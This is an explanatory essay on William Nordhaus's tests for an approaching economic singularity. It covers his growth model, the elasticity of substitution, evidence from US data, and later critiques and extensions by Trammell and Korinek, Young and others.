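# Testing for an Approaching Economic Singularity: Nordhaus's Tests and Their Successors

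## What an economic singularity is and the growth model behind the tests

An economic singularity is a regime in which growth keeps accelerating because machines replace labour. The idea comes from computer science, where forecasters extrapolate the long fall in the cost of computing and conclude that machines will one day match, and then surpass, human intelligence. The Yale economist William Nordhaus asked what would have to be true of an economy for such machines to speed up growth, and whether US data show any sign of this happening. He gave his first answer in a working paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015), reworked the theory in a revision under the same title (Nordhaus 2017), and published the final article in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* (Nordhaus 2021). In all three versions he concluded that "the Singularity is not near."

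That verdict rests on a small growth model, which Nordhaus motivates with a doubt about the computer scientists' evidence. He estimates that the real cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. (The scale of his chart fits that figure only if it means 53% more computation per dollar each year, because a price that more than halved every year would have fallen much further.) Even a trend this fast need not affect total output. Consumers may love their phones, Nordhaus remarks, but "they cannot eat the electronic output", and the economy also runs on labour, energy and materials.

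How much a business saves from a given fall in the price of computing depends on how much else computing can replace. If a bakery spends 2% of its budget on computing, and computing becomes free while nothing else changes, its costs fall by 2% once, and further progress in chips saves it nothing more. If cheap computing can also replace the bookkeeper, the driver and eventually the baker, the savings keep growing for as long as computers improve.

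### Three claims under one name

People use the word "singularity" for at least three claims, and it is possible to believe one without the others.

The oldest concerns intelligence. In 1965 the mathematician Irving Good described a machine that could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, so the first would be the last invention humans ever needed to make. Writers now speak of superintelligence, an intellect well beyond the best human minds in practically every field. This claim about what machines can do does not directly imply any growth rate. Also in 1965, the economist and computer science pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that computers would soon be able to do anything a person can do, yet he forecast only a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". Nordhaus thinks these two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because productivity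 would probably accelerate a great deal if Simon was right about the computers.

With faster growth, by contrast, the economy moves to a higher growth rate and stays there. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023), a survey of the theoretical literature, cites forecasts that generative AI could double productivity growth over a decade or so, which would be a mild case. It also describes a far more extreme case, a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines become cheap enough to do human work. Growth in that model jumps from 4.3% a year to 45%, then holds steady because production still depends on land, which is in fixed supply.

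The remaining claim, which Nordhaus calls Singularity, is that the growth rate keeps rising without limit. Since a steadily rising rate has no obvious starting point, he dates the Singularity to the year in which growth passes 20%, a pace at which output doubles in less than four years. This threshold is a convention, and passing it does not show that the growth rate will rise without limit, since Hanson's economy would pass it in one jump and never accelerate again.

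### Elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily one thing replaces another. Suppose tea becomes 10% cheaper relative to coffee. If a household then drinks about 20% more tea relative to coffee, the elasticity is 2. If it drinks only about 5% more, the elasticity is 0.5.

The shares of the household's budget matter for growth. At an elasticity of 2, the household buys enough extra tea to outweigh the lower price, so tea's share of the budget rises. At 0.5, the household still drinks more tea, but not enough to offset the lower price, so tea's share falls. At exactly one, the two effects cancel and the shares don't change.

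Trammell and Korinek give examples of different elasticities. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since nobody would buy more left shoes than right ones, however cheap the left ones were. Food is a poor substitute for other goods, which is why people spent a larger share of their incomes on it when it was scarce. Factory goods easily replaced handmade ones, and people spent a larger share of their incomes on them as they became plentiful. The question for computing is whether information will take a smaller share of spending as it gets cheaper, as food did, or a larger share, as factory goods did.

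### When consumers do the substituting

Substitution can happen in what people buy or in how firms produce, and the two have very different consequences. Nordhaus takes consumers first. He imagines an economy with two products, information and handicrafts, and a single all-purpose input that can make either. Productivity rises quickly in information, at a rate h₁, and slowly in handicrafts, at h₂, so information gets steadily cheaper. Total consumption then grows at an average of the two rates, weighted by the shares of spending w₁ and w₂:

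growth of consumption = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

The ratio of the shares, w₁/w₂, changes at the rate (σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂).

Overall growth therefore changes as spending moves between the sectors, even if nothing changes within either one. This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, who in the 1960s drew attention to activities such as live performance, where productivity hardly rises and costs climb. If σ is below one, almost all spending gradually shifts to handicrafts and growth falls towards h₂, which is Baumol's "cost disease". If σ is above one, spending shifts to information instead and growth rises towards h₁, which Nordhaus calls "cost euphoria".

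Consumption growth cannot exceed h₁, however, no matter how much consumers switch to information. It is an average of the sectors' productivity growth rates, and h₁, the information sector's rate, is the largest of them. In the first version of the paper, Nordhaus called this outcome a demand-side Singularity. By 2017 he had dropped the label and stated that unbounded growth can arise only from substitution in production.

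The climb is also slow. With h₁ at 10%, h₂ at zero and σ at 1.25, the ratio of the shares rises by 2.5% a year. Nordhaus applies this to computers, which made up about 2.0% of consumer spending in 2000. After a decade their share would reach 2.6%, and the growth rate of consumption would be 0.06 percentage points higher.

### When firms do the substituting

Production differs from consumption because its output can be used as an input. An economy that installs more computers can produce more of everything, including more computers, whereas a household that streams more films does not make films easier to produce.

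Nordhaus builds this into a standard growth model with one product, which people can either consume or install as capital. There are two inputs. K is information capital: computers, communication equipment, software and similar assets. L is labour, into which he sweeps every other input for simplicity. Output is

Y = F(AK, L)

where A is the productivity of capital and AK is effective capital, so that a thousand computers count as two thousand once each is twice as good. Doubling both AK and L doubles output.

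People save a constant fraction s of output and turn it into new capital, while a fraction d of the existing stock wears out each year. Capital therefore grows at the rate sY/K − d. A grows at a constant rate h and labour at a constant rate n. Nothing in the model makes labour itself more productive, which is a severe assumption, but it isolates the effect of better machines. Putting the pieces together gives

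growth of Y = α(h + sY/K − d) + (1 − α)n

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. Nobody can observe α directly, but under perfect competition each input earns what it adds to output, so α equals the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital. Nordhaus relies on this equality when he applies the model to data.

Better machines and steady saving make effective capital grow faster than labour, and the long-run result depends on how α responds. If σ is constant, the expression that Trammell and Korinek give for an input's share of output leads to a simple rule:

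capital's share ÷ labour's share is proportional to (AK/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

If σ is below one, say 0.8, the exponent is −0.25, and every doubling of effective capital per worker cuts the ratio of capital's share to labour's by about 16%. Capital's share falls towards zero and growth falls to n, the growth rate of labour, so output per head stops rising. This happens even though computers keep improving, because the economy is short of labour and more computing does not relieve the shortage.

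When σ equals one, the Cobb-Douglas case, the exponent is zero and the shares stay constant. Growth settles at n + hα/(1 − α). With a fixed labour force (n = 0), a capital share (α) of one third and machines improving by 10% a year (h = 0.10), the economy grows at a steady 5% a year for ever, which is fast by historical standards.

With σ above one the exponent is positive, capital's share rises towards one, and the labour term drops out of the growth equation. What remains is

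growth of Y = h + sY/K − d

Once labour hardly matters, output is proportional to effective capital, Y = cAK for some constant c, so output per unit of capital, Y/K, equals cA and grows at the rate h. The middle term therefore grows exponentially, doubling about every seven years if h is 10%. Each unit of capital yields more output than it did the year before, and a fixed fraction of that output is invested in more capital, so the growth rate rises without limit.

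Robin Hanson noted an odd feature of this result in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias: growth accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. All the acceleration comes from the rising weight of capital and from its use in producing more capital. According to Trammell and Korinek, if σ is above one but A stays fixed, accumulation alone can sustain exponential growth, but only at a constant rate. For growth to accelerate, A must keep rising without an upper limit, though not necessarily at the constant percentage rate Nordhaus assumes. Trammell and Korinek also classify the outcome as the milder of two kinds of growth explosion, in which the growth rate has no ceiling but is finite at every date. In the other kind, output would become infinite within a finite time, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

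The model does not explain why σ should be above one in the first place. Nordhaus treats it as a number to estimate. In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek hold that the elasticity between capital and labour today is no higher than one, and they take the central question to be whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth by itself. On that reading σ is something AI might change, possibly quite late. (Explosive growth can also come about by other routes, such as the automation of research, which this model leaves out.)

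### The simulation

Nordhaus found the result surprising, so he checked it with a numerical example. He held labour fixed, let A grow by 10% a year and set σ at 1.25. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. He later uses this relationship to convert trends in US data into dates.

The wait is so long because the exponent in the share rule is only 0.2 at σ = 1.25. For capital's share to go from one third to 80%, the ratio of capital's share to labour's has to rise eightfold, from 0.5 to 4, and that takes a 32,768-fold increase in effective capital per worker. At 15% a year, an illustrative pace that adds some accumulation to the 10% improvement in quality, the increase takes about 75 years. The timing is very sensitive to σ. If the elasticity were 2, a 64-fold increase would be enough, which would take about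 30 years at the same pace. Nordhaus adds that the singularity still arrives if capital grows more slowly, but much later.

By year 80 of the simulation, wages are growing by 200% a year, while labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Both can happen because capital and labour are good but imperfect substitutes in the model, so a worker with more and better machines still adds more to output than before. Under the wage formula in Trammell and Korinek, with labour fixed and σ at 1.25, wages rise in proportion to output raised to the power 0.8. A tenfold rise in output then multiplies wages by about 6.3 and cuts labour's share of income by 37%.

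The rise in wages depends on machines being imperfect substitutes for workers. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines could replace workers perfectly, better machines alone would not change wages, and wages could fall if land or some other fixed input also limited production.

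## Nordhaus's tests and what they found in US data

In Nordhaus's model, cheap computing speeds up growth only if it takes a rising share of consumer spending or of firms' production inputs. He looks for signs of this in official US statistics, with one test on consumer spending and six on production. The figures that follow come from his 2017 revision, whose appendices give the regressions.

### Consumer spending

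Nordhaus tests whether, across all consumer goods and services, those that get cheaper take a growing share of household budgets. He uses spending and price data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts. The data go back to 1929 and cover up to 90 categories. He regresses the change in each category's share of spending on the change in its relative price, both in logarithms. A positive coefficient means that categories lost share as they got cheaper, so demand was inelastic. If the elasticity σ is constant, the coefficient equals 1 − σ.

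Pooling all periods gives a coefficient of 0.19, which implies an elasticity of about 0.8. A category whose relative price fell by 10% typically lost about 2% of its share. This is a mild form of Baumol's cost disease, and Nordhaus estimates that it has slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The pooled figure hides a large fall in the coefficient over time, from 0.90 for 1948–69 to 0.06 for 1969–90 and −0.17 for 1990–2013. The last figure would imply an elasticity of about 1.17, which points to cost euphoria, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from an elasticity of one. The evidence for inelastic demand therefore comes mostly from before the personal computer.

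Nordhaus also looks separately at six information categories between 1990 and 2012. Relative prices fell in all six, but only three gained share. Information equipment became 21.1% cheaper a year and its share grew by 4.7% a year, while video equipment became 11.1% cheaper a year and lost share. The share of internet access grew by far the fastest, at 24.7% a year, although its price fell by only 5.4% a year. This growth probably reflects households going online for the first time more than any response to price. As a group the six gained share in every sub-period, but Nordhaus finds no consistent pattern of elastic demand among them.

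### The elasticity between capital and labour

The first production test is whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, which the model requires for a singularity. Nordhaus cites earlier estimates that range from 0.7, for US manufacturing, to about 1.25, and then makes his own from Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) data on non-farm businesses.

Nordhaus starts from the model's rule for income shares. Capital per worker rose over the period, so if technology favoured neither input, a rise in capital's share relative to labour's would be a sign of easy substitution between them. But technology may have favoured one of them, which could also have moved the shares. He therefore runs the regression with and without a time trend, which absorbs any steady bias in technology, and runs each version with and without a correction for errors that persist from year to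 year.

| Period | No trend | No trend, corrected | Trend | Trend, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 1948–1965 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Every estimate of the elasticity that includes a trend is below one, while both full-period estimates without a trend are above one. Nordhaus concludes that the elasticity is close to one and scores the test as ambiguous, but adds that the elasticity seems to have been higher in recent decades. The estimates with a trend are arguably preferable, because in the singularity model technology favours capital year after year. This argument is weaker if the official statistics, which adjust capital for quality, already count a better machine as more capital.

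In a second calculation, Nordhaus compares information capital with other kinds of capital by measuring how much each type's share of the total stock rose as its relative price fell. Over 1929–2015, the elasticity is 1.57 for information-processing equipment and 3.46 for intellectual property products, a category that includes software, research and development, and entertainment. For 2000–2015, the figures are only 0.71 and 1.28, and the figure for computers alone is 0.60. These elasticities measure how firms divided their investment among types of capital, so they are at best indirect evidence on whether computers can replace workers.

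### Productivity growth

The model's most direct prediction is that growth speeds up. Nordhaus looks for this in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. His decade-by-decade series covers 1890 to 2014 and combines historical estimates with BLS figures from 1948 onwards.

TFP growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and was much slower after 1970. It averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014. Nordhaus calls the result "decidedly negative". He acknowledges that a positive result would have been harder to interpret, because productivity can accelerate for reasons unrelated to computers.

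### Capital's share and the date of 2100

The model also predicts a rising capital share. Nordhaus measures this as the share of US income that does not go to employee pay, using data from 1948 to 2015 for the whole economy and for non-farm businesses. The share changed little for decades and then began to climb. In his regressions, it rises by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990. Since 2000, it rises by 0.42 points a year in non-farm businesses and 0.47 in the whole economy.

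This is one of the two tests that Nordhaus scores as positive, but he is wary of it. His measure of capital income also includes depreciation, mineral royalties, the earnings of the self-employed and even some labour income. Other economists suspect that much of the rise comes from housing or measurement error, so he treats his estimate as an upper bound. He also says nobody understands the causes of the rise well enough to link it to better computers.

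Nordhaus nevertheless uses the trend to estimate when capital's share will reach 80%, the level that marks the singularity in his simulation. The share was roughly 40% in 2015, and at 0.47 percentage points a year it would take about 85 years to rise the remaining 40 points. His estimate is therefore 2100, give or take 20 years depending on which years the regression covers. He calls such a projection "clearly a primitive exercise". At the slower pace since 1990, the rise would take about 200 years.

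### The amount and the make-up of capital

Two further tests concern the capital stock. In one, Nordhaus expects quality-adjusted capital to grow faster and faster relative to output. Instead, the ratio of capital to output fell between 1960 and 2012, by 0.5% a year up to 1990, 1.2% a year in the 1990s and 0.2% a year after 2000. Information-processing equipment grew faster than output, but by a shrinking margin: 6.4% a year before 1990, 5.5% in the 1990s and 3.9% after 2000. It was also too small a part of the capital stock to raise the overall ratio.

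The model does not strictly imply that the ratio of effective capital (AK) to output rises ever faster. With a fixed labour force, the ratio grows at (1 − α) times the growth rate of effective capital, where α is capital's share. When α reaches 80% and output is growing by 20% a year, effective capital is growing by 25% a year and the ratio by only 5%. Later the ratio levels off, because output becomes proportional to effective capital. But the ratio should still be rising on the way to a singularity, so the falling ratio in the data counts against one.

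The other test is whether information capital makes up a growing share of all private capital, as it must to take over production. Measured at current cost, the shares changed as follows.

| Share of private fixed assets | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property products | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| of which research and development | 1.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| of which software | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
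| Information-processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| of which computers | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Nordhaus scores this test as positive too, although the share of computers and other information equipment fell after 1990. All of the gain since then came from intellectual property. More than half of that category is research and development, which includes work on drugs and aircraft as well as software.

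Nordhaus finds that if information capital's share of the capital stock kept growing as it did from 1960 to 2012, it would not reach 80% within a century. The combined share of its two main categories rose from 4.6% to 10.1% in those 52 years, or about 1.5% a year, and at that pace would take roughly another 137 years to reach 80%. The 80% mark comes from the simulation, where it refers to capital's share of income, so it is only a loose guide here.

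### Do the statistics miss the growth?

All of these tests rely on official statistics, and Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that those statistics were missing a surge in productivity from Silicon Valley. If a phone gets better and its price stays the same, statisticians should record a price cut and therefore more real output. If they miss the improvement, they understate growth.

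Nordhaus accepts that this happens. He reports that, as of 2016, the BLS made no explicit quality adjustment for mobile phones. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 to make and took pictures as good as those from a separate $100 to $200 camera. He crudely estimates that the resulting boom in photography was worth about $25 billion to consumers in 2015, roughly a tenth of what they spent on phones, telecommunications and internet access.

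He then argues that such errors distort total growth only when they occur in what consumers buy directly. Suppose an airline uses underpriced internet services to fill its planes better. Statisticians may miss the improvement in the internet services, but they still count the extra passengers, so the gain appears as higher airline productivity. In 2002 businesses bought 77% of information technology (IT) goods and services, and consumers bought the other 23%, equal to about 2.5% of GDP.

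Nordhaus next supposes that statisticians understate productivity growth in these consumer products by 10% a year, which he regards as surely an upper bound. In both the 2015 and 2017 drafts, he puts the effect on aggregate productivity growth at 0.025 percentage points a year and says that it "hardly makes a dent" in the productivity slowdown. That figure is too small by a factor of ten, because 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%. It is also inconsistent with his calculation for telecommunications, where an error of 2 points a year, applied to 2.3% of consumer spending, comes to 0.05 points. An error five times as large on a similar base should have about five times that effect.

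The correction matters much more for the slowdown than for the singularity. Adding 0.25 percentage points to measured TFP growth of 1.0% a year would raise it by a quarter. But a constant error changes growth by the same amount every year, so it cannot mask an acceleration. The error would have to keep growing to do that, and even with the upper-bound correction, growth in 2000–2014 was only about 1.25% a year.

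Nordhaus's formal test follows from the airline example. If statisticians were badly underestimating improvements in IT, the unexplained gains should appear as accelerating measured productivity in the industries that use it. He compares BLS productivity figures for 1987–2000 and 2000–2014 across 34 industries and sectors. Productivity growth slowed in 20 of them and rose in 14. Computer and electronic products had the fastest growth over the whole period, but slowed from 11.0% a year to 4.5%. Data processing and internet publishing had the largest acceleration, from −5.0% to 3.0%, but oil and gas extraction came next, and Nordhaus sees no general pattern. The test works best for products that are easy to measure, such as steel or corn. It is much weaker for finance and health care, where statisticians could also miss the gains from IT when they measure those industries' output.

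Later research has mostly gone against Varian. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf (2016) and Chad Syverson, in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2017), concluded that unmeasured digital gains cannot explain why productivity growth fell. Alwyn Young, in *Dark Matter* (2025), goes further and finds that US statistics overstate the gains from using computers.

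Young's method relies on the market effects of real productivity gains. When an industry becomes more productive, its price should fall and its customers should buy more, in proportions that depend on supply and demand. Young estimates this relationship across US industries and finds that industries that buy many computer and electronic components depart from the usual pattern, in a way consistent with statisticians overstating their improvement. For each percentage point of an industry's costs spent on these components, its output and productivity growth are overstated by about 0.3 percentage points a year.

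A separate check supports this reading. If the data overstate an industry's output, they also overstate its customers' inputs and so understate those customers' productivity. As this implies, measured productivity grew faster in industries that used many computer components themselves, and more slowly in industries whose suppliers used many.

In total, Young attributes about an eighth of measured US output growth between 2000 and 2021, and half of TFP growth, to this overstatement. That would make the result of Nordhaus's productivity test more negative than he thought. Young's estimate does not fully answer Varian, though, because the method can detect only errors involving products that are sold. Neither Young's calculation nor GDP includes the value of a free search engine or map to its user.

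### The scoreboard

Nordhaus sums up the six production tests in a scoreboard and gives a waiting time for the two that came out positive.

| Test | Sign of a singularity | US data | Result | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above one | 0.66 to 1.12 for 1948–2014 | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth | Accelerating | TFP growth of 1.0% a year in 2000–2014, far below the 1950s | Negative | – |
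| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up about 0.47 points a year since 2000 | Positive | 100 years, give or take 20 |
| Capital-output ratio | Rising ever faster | Down 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative | – |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Intellectual property up, information equipment down since 1990 | Positive | Over 100 years |
| Mismeasurement | Productivity accelerating outside IT | No general acceleration | Negative | – |

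The capital-share entry rounds up the 85 years that separate 2015 from 2100.

In 2015, Nordhaus's list had tests on the price of capital and on wages instead of the elasticity and mismeasurement tests. If a singularity were approaching, the price of capital should fall ever faster relative to wages, and wages should grow ever faster. The 2017 appendix still contains the wage data, which point away from a singularity, as real wage growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% a year from 2000 to 2013. The change of tests made the overall results less one-sided because the result for the elasticity, the most important number in the model, was ambiguous.

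In the opening pages of the 2021 article, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, Nordhaus calls his conclusion "tentative" and says that the tests can give early warning of a singularity. Much of the evidence was already old by then. In the article's archive, *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021), the main data files for consumer spending and the capital stock date from June 2014. Nordhaus last changed the productivity spreadsheets in 2019, and one of them has October 2016 in its name.

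## Whether the results show that a singularity is far off

Nordhaus's tests describe the US economy up to about 2015, but his conclusion is about the future. To get from one to the other, he needs four premises:

1. A singularity would come about through capital replacing labour in production.
2. The indicators would move well before growth does.
3. The indicators have barely moved.
4. Their trends will continue.

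The evidence that the indicators have barely moved is good. The other three premises are much more doubtful.

### Other routes to a singularity

A test of one mechanism for a singularity can only provide evidence against that mechanism. Robin Hanson accepted the test results in an Overcoming Bias post about the 2015 draft, but called the model "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity".

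Trammell and Korinek treat the paper similarly in their survey. In the 2023 version, they describe the tests as a check on whether growth will rise through the two kinds of substitution that Nordhaus models. They report his view that the evidence is, on balance, against such a rise, and say that a thorough discussion is beyond their scope.

In the 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek cite Nordhaus for four findings: the elasticity between capital and labour is still below one, growth is not rising, information technology's share of capital is not soaring, and any rise in capital's share of income is modest and easy to explain in other ways. They add in a footnote that updating his analysis to 2025 does not change these conclusions. On the elasticity they go further than Nordhaus, who scored that test as ambiguous. Yet they do not infer that a singularity is far off, because the lack of visible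 effects "cannot definitively refute the possibility of imminent dramatic change".

Their survey describes two routes that the tests could easily miss. In the first, machines take over tasks one at a time. Suppose output requires many tasks and more of one cannot easily make up for less of another. As machines take over some tasks, workers move to the rest and get more of each done, so automation has the same effect as making workers more productive. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the economy can settle into steady growth with a steady capital share. Growth takes off only when machines can do every task, or when automation outruns the supply of capital. An economy could therefore have automated most tasks while Nordhaus's tests still came out negative.

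The other route is the automation of research. Here Trammell and Korinek use a standard equation, in which T is the level of technology and R is research effort:

growth of T is proportional to R^λ ÷ T^β

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much extra research effort helps. If machines do the research, research effort, R, can grow along with output, and growth accelerates without limit if λ is larger than β. Production can still depend on workers while this happens, so growth can accelerate before the elasticity or capital's share changes.

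The survey cites an estimate of about one third for λ/β across the whole economy, which is too low for automated research to cause an explosion by itself. The figure is about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software. These industry figures may be too high, because they leave out what each industry gains from research done elsewhere. Automated research might also need data from real-world activity, which would make its speed depend on the economy's.

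Nordhaus set aside models in which research causes explosive growth because productivity had not accelerated and because the models assume no diminishing returns to inventive effort. The estimates for chips and software weaken the second reason, since they allow for diminishing returns and still do not rule out explosive growth.

### What past machines reveal about the elasticity

Most later estimates of the elasticity are lower than Nordhaus's. *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) summarises two large reviews. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found that three quarters were below one. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish some results more readily than others, their estimate was about 0.5. Michael Knoblach and colleagues (2020) reviewed 77 studies of the United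 States and put the plausible range at 0.45 to 0.87. Young's own estimate, from 61 US industries between 1987 and 2021, is about 0.5. At that value, the test that Nordhaus scored as ambiguous would be negative.

All such estimates depend on strong assumptions. Economists showed in the 1970s that data on inputs, output and prices alone cannot separate the elasticity from the bias of technology, which is why Nordhaus's estimates change so much when he adds a time trend. Young separates the two by assuming that shocks to the productivity of different inputs are unrelated, an assumption he calls "heroic".

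A low elasticity is also hard to reconcile with Nordhaus's assumption that capital becomes steadily more productive. Given Young's growth figures, an elasticity of one half implies that the measured productivity of capital fell by about 0.9% a year between 1987 and 2021. Young suggests that task automation could be the cause, because when firms spread the same capital over more tasks, each unit appears less productive. If so, the US economy has behaved more like the task model than like Nordhaus's. The evidence is not conclusive, because task shifting accounts for at most a third of TFP growth in Young's best-fitting model.

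It is also unclear how far these numbers apply to AI. They describe the machines that firms were using at the time, and a system that could do any office job might replace workers far more easily than a spreadsheet does. Nordhaus makes a similar point, arguing that earlier inventions multiplied human work, whereas the singularity would replace human intelligence. Cutting the number of pilots in a plane from two to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to zero makes output per pilot infinite, so data from the first cut are a poor guide to the second. The past estimates still provide some evidence, because electricity and computers also replaced a lot of human work without clearly pushing the elasticity above one.

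### How much warning the tests would give

In 2017 Nordhaus wrote that a future in which nearly all income goes to capital "will flash warning signals", leaving people time to prepare. The warning is long in his simulation, where the elasticity is 1.25 from the start. If effective capital per worker grew by 15% a year, capital's share would pass 50% about fifty years before it reached 80%.

In a discussion of Nordhaus's paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that machine intelligence might start improving itself only after crossing some threshold. The effect would then be "almost by definition invisible in present data".

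Some of the models in Trammell and Korinek's survey have such a threshold. If robots that can do all human work are possible but expensive, firms buy none until a robot costs less than the workers it would replace, and until then the economy grows as usual. Hanson's model, with its single jump in growth, works this way. Rising wages could bring an economy to this point even if robots never got cheaper. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect rapid growth to arrive eventually, "whether or not economic data suggest that it is imminent".

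Research could also change suddenly. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Better software could therefore double the research workforce with little prior change in the capital stock.

This objection shows only that the warning could be short. In the robot model, the cost of a robot falls towards the cost of a worker before anyone buys robots, so an economist tracking both costs would see the threshold coming. After the threshold, firms would need time to build the robots, and their spending would appear in investment data. Measures closer to the technology should therefore move before productivity or capital's share does. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*,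 however, favours direct measures of economic impact over such leading indicators.

### The capital-output ratio can point either way

Nordhaus counts a falling capital-output ratio as evidence against a singularity, but in his model the sign depends on how statisticians measure capital. If they adjust fully for quality, they measure AK/Y, which rises towards a ceiling. If they count machines without adjusting for quality, they measure K/Y. With a fixed labour force, this ratio changes at the rate

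growth of K/Y = (1 − α) × growth of K − αh

where α is capital's share and h is the rate at which machines improve. If α is one third and h is 10%, K/Y falls whenever the number of machines grows by less than 5% a year. Once it starts to fall, it keeps falling all the way to the singularity, because a rising α raises that 5% limit. When α reaches 80% and output is growing by 20% a year, the number of machines is growing by 15% and K/Y is falling by 5%.

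The ratio falls because better machines each produce more output. In the *catchup growth technical note*, a paper from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, the ratio for a fully automated economy is one divided by the annual output of a unit of capital. If a dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, the ratio is 2. If a dollar of better machines produces a dollar of output a year, the ratio falls to 1 and the economy grows faster, provided it invests the same fraction of its output.

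The official figures Nordhaus uses are corrected for quality, so they are meant to be closer to AK/Y. If those corrections are incomplete, the ratio could fall even as a singularity approached. The fall of 0.2% a year he found after 2000 is too small to rule this out.

### How far the indicators have moved

The tests support the claim that little had changed by 2015. The clearest movement towards a singularity was the rise in capital's share of income, though part of that rise may be unrelated to machines.

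Matthew Rognlie examined one possible cause, housing, in 2015. National accounts treat homeowners as landlords who rent their homes to themselves, and count most of this imaginary rent as income from capital. If housing becomes more expensive, capital's share can rise without any change in technology. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin studied another possible cause, measurement error, in 2013. A plumber who owns a business earns one income that is partly pay and partly profit. Statisticians need a rule for splitting it, and a poor rule can make labour's share appear to fall.

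Owner-occupied housing cannot explain most of the rise in capital's share that Nordhaus found. Housing is a large part of capital income in his figures for the whole economy but not in those for non-farm businesses, where capital's share rose almost as fast. Measurement error could affect both series. If half of the rise were spurious, a straight-line trend would take about 170 years instead of 85 to bring capital's share to 80%. If the elasticity of substitution is about one half, more effective capital per worker would lower capital's share, so even a genuine rise would need a different explanation from the one in his model.

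### Extending the trend

Nordhaus reached his date of 2100 by extending a straight line, but the share formula in his model implies that the wait depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. When capital's share rises from 40% to 80%, the ratio of capital's share to labour's rises sixfold, from two thirds to 4. The table shows how much effective capital per worker (AK/L) must grow to produce this rise, and how long that takes at 10% a year.

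| Elasticity | Required rise in AK/L | Years at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 363 million-fold | 207 |
| 1.25 | 7,776-fold | 94 |
| 1.5 | 216-fold | 56 |
| 2 | 36-fold | 38 |

At an elasticity of 1.25, these assumptions imply that capital's share initially rises by about 0.46 percentage points a year, almost exactly the trend since 2000. The share would reach 80% in 94 years, close to the 85 years given by the straight-line projection. That projection is therefore reasonable if nothing changes. But if AI raised the elasticity to 2, the share would reach 80% in 38 years, even if AK/L grew no faster than before. If the elasticity stayed at one half, capital's share would fall and never reach 80%.

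Extending a different trend gives a very different date. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI systems may need about 10,000 times as much data as a person to learn a comparable skill, and that this multiple has been halving roughly every year. At that pace, AI systems would need no more data than people in about 13 years. That could change the elasticity that Nordhaus's projection holds fixed, though it would not guarantee fast growth.

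*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes different paths of AI capability and works out what each would mean for GDP and labour's share of income up to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. This method does not depend on past economic trends continuing, but its results are only as reliable as its assumptions about AI capability.

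### Short trends and the long run

A much longer record, however, suggests that the steady growth of the past century or so may not last. In 2020 the researcher David Roodman fitted a model to the long-run history of economic growth. Over most of that history, growth sped up as the economy got larger, and output roughly followed a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, though nobody expects output to become infinite.

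When Nordhaus's article appeared in print, members of the Effective Altruism Forum debated how to weigh it against Roodman's projection in the thread *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*. One participant asked whether Nordhaus's paper deserved more weight because it was more detailed. Max Daniel disagreed, arguing that each model is more detailed in a different way, since Roodman's includes random shocks and Nordhaus's includes more theory about how inputs combine. The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Daniel and added that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data and on a model with much stronger assumptions about technological change.

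Christiano still thought the test results were evidence against an early singularity. He argued that periods of acceleration tend to cluster, and so do periods of stagnation. Roodman's model doesn't account for this clustering. Since growth had been relatively stagnant for about 40 years, Christiano would delay Roodman's projection by at least 20 to 40 years.

He also suggested that population growth may have driven past acceleration. More people produced more ideas, which raised output and allowed the population to grow further. That loop stops working once people choose to have fewer children as they get richer. In the survey by Trammell and Korinek, full automation restores it, because machines replace people and an economy can build more machines as output grows. Roodman's curve could therefore resume after a long pause, but its past shape can't be used to predict when.

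Christiano said that, based only on economic arguments of this kind, he would probably put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, though he still saw a meaningful chance of one soon. Another participant had read Nordhaus as implying a chance of at most about 10%.

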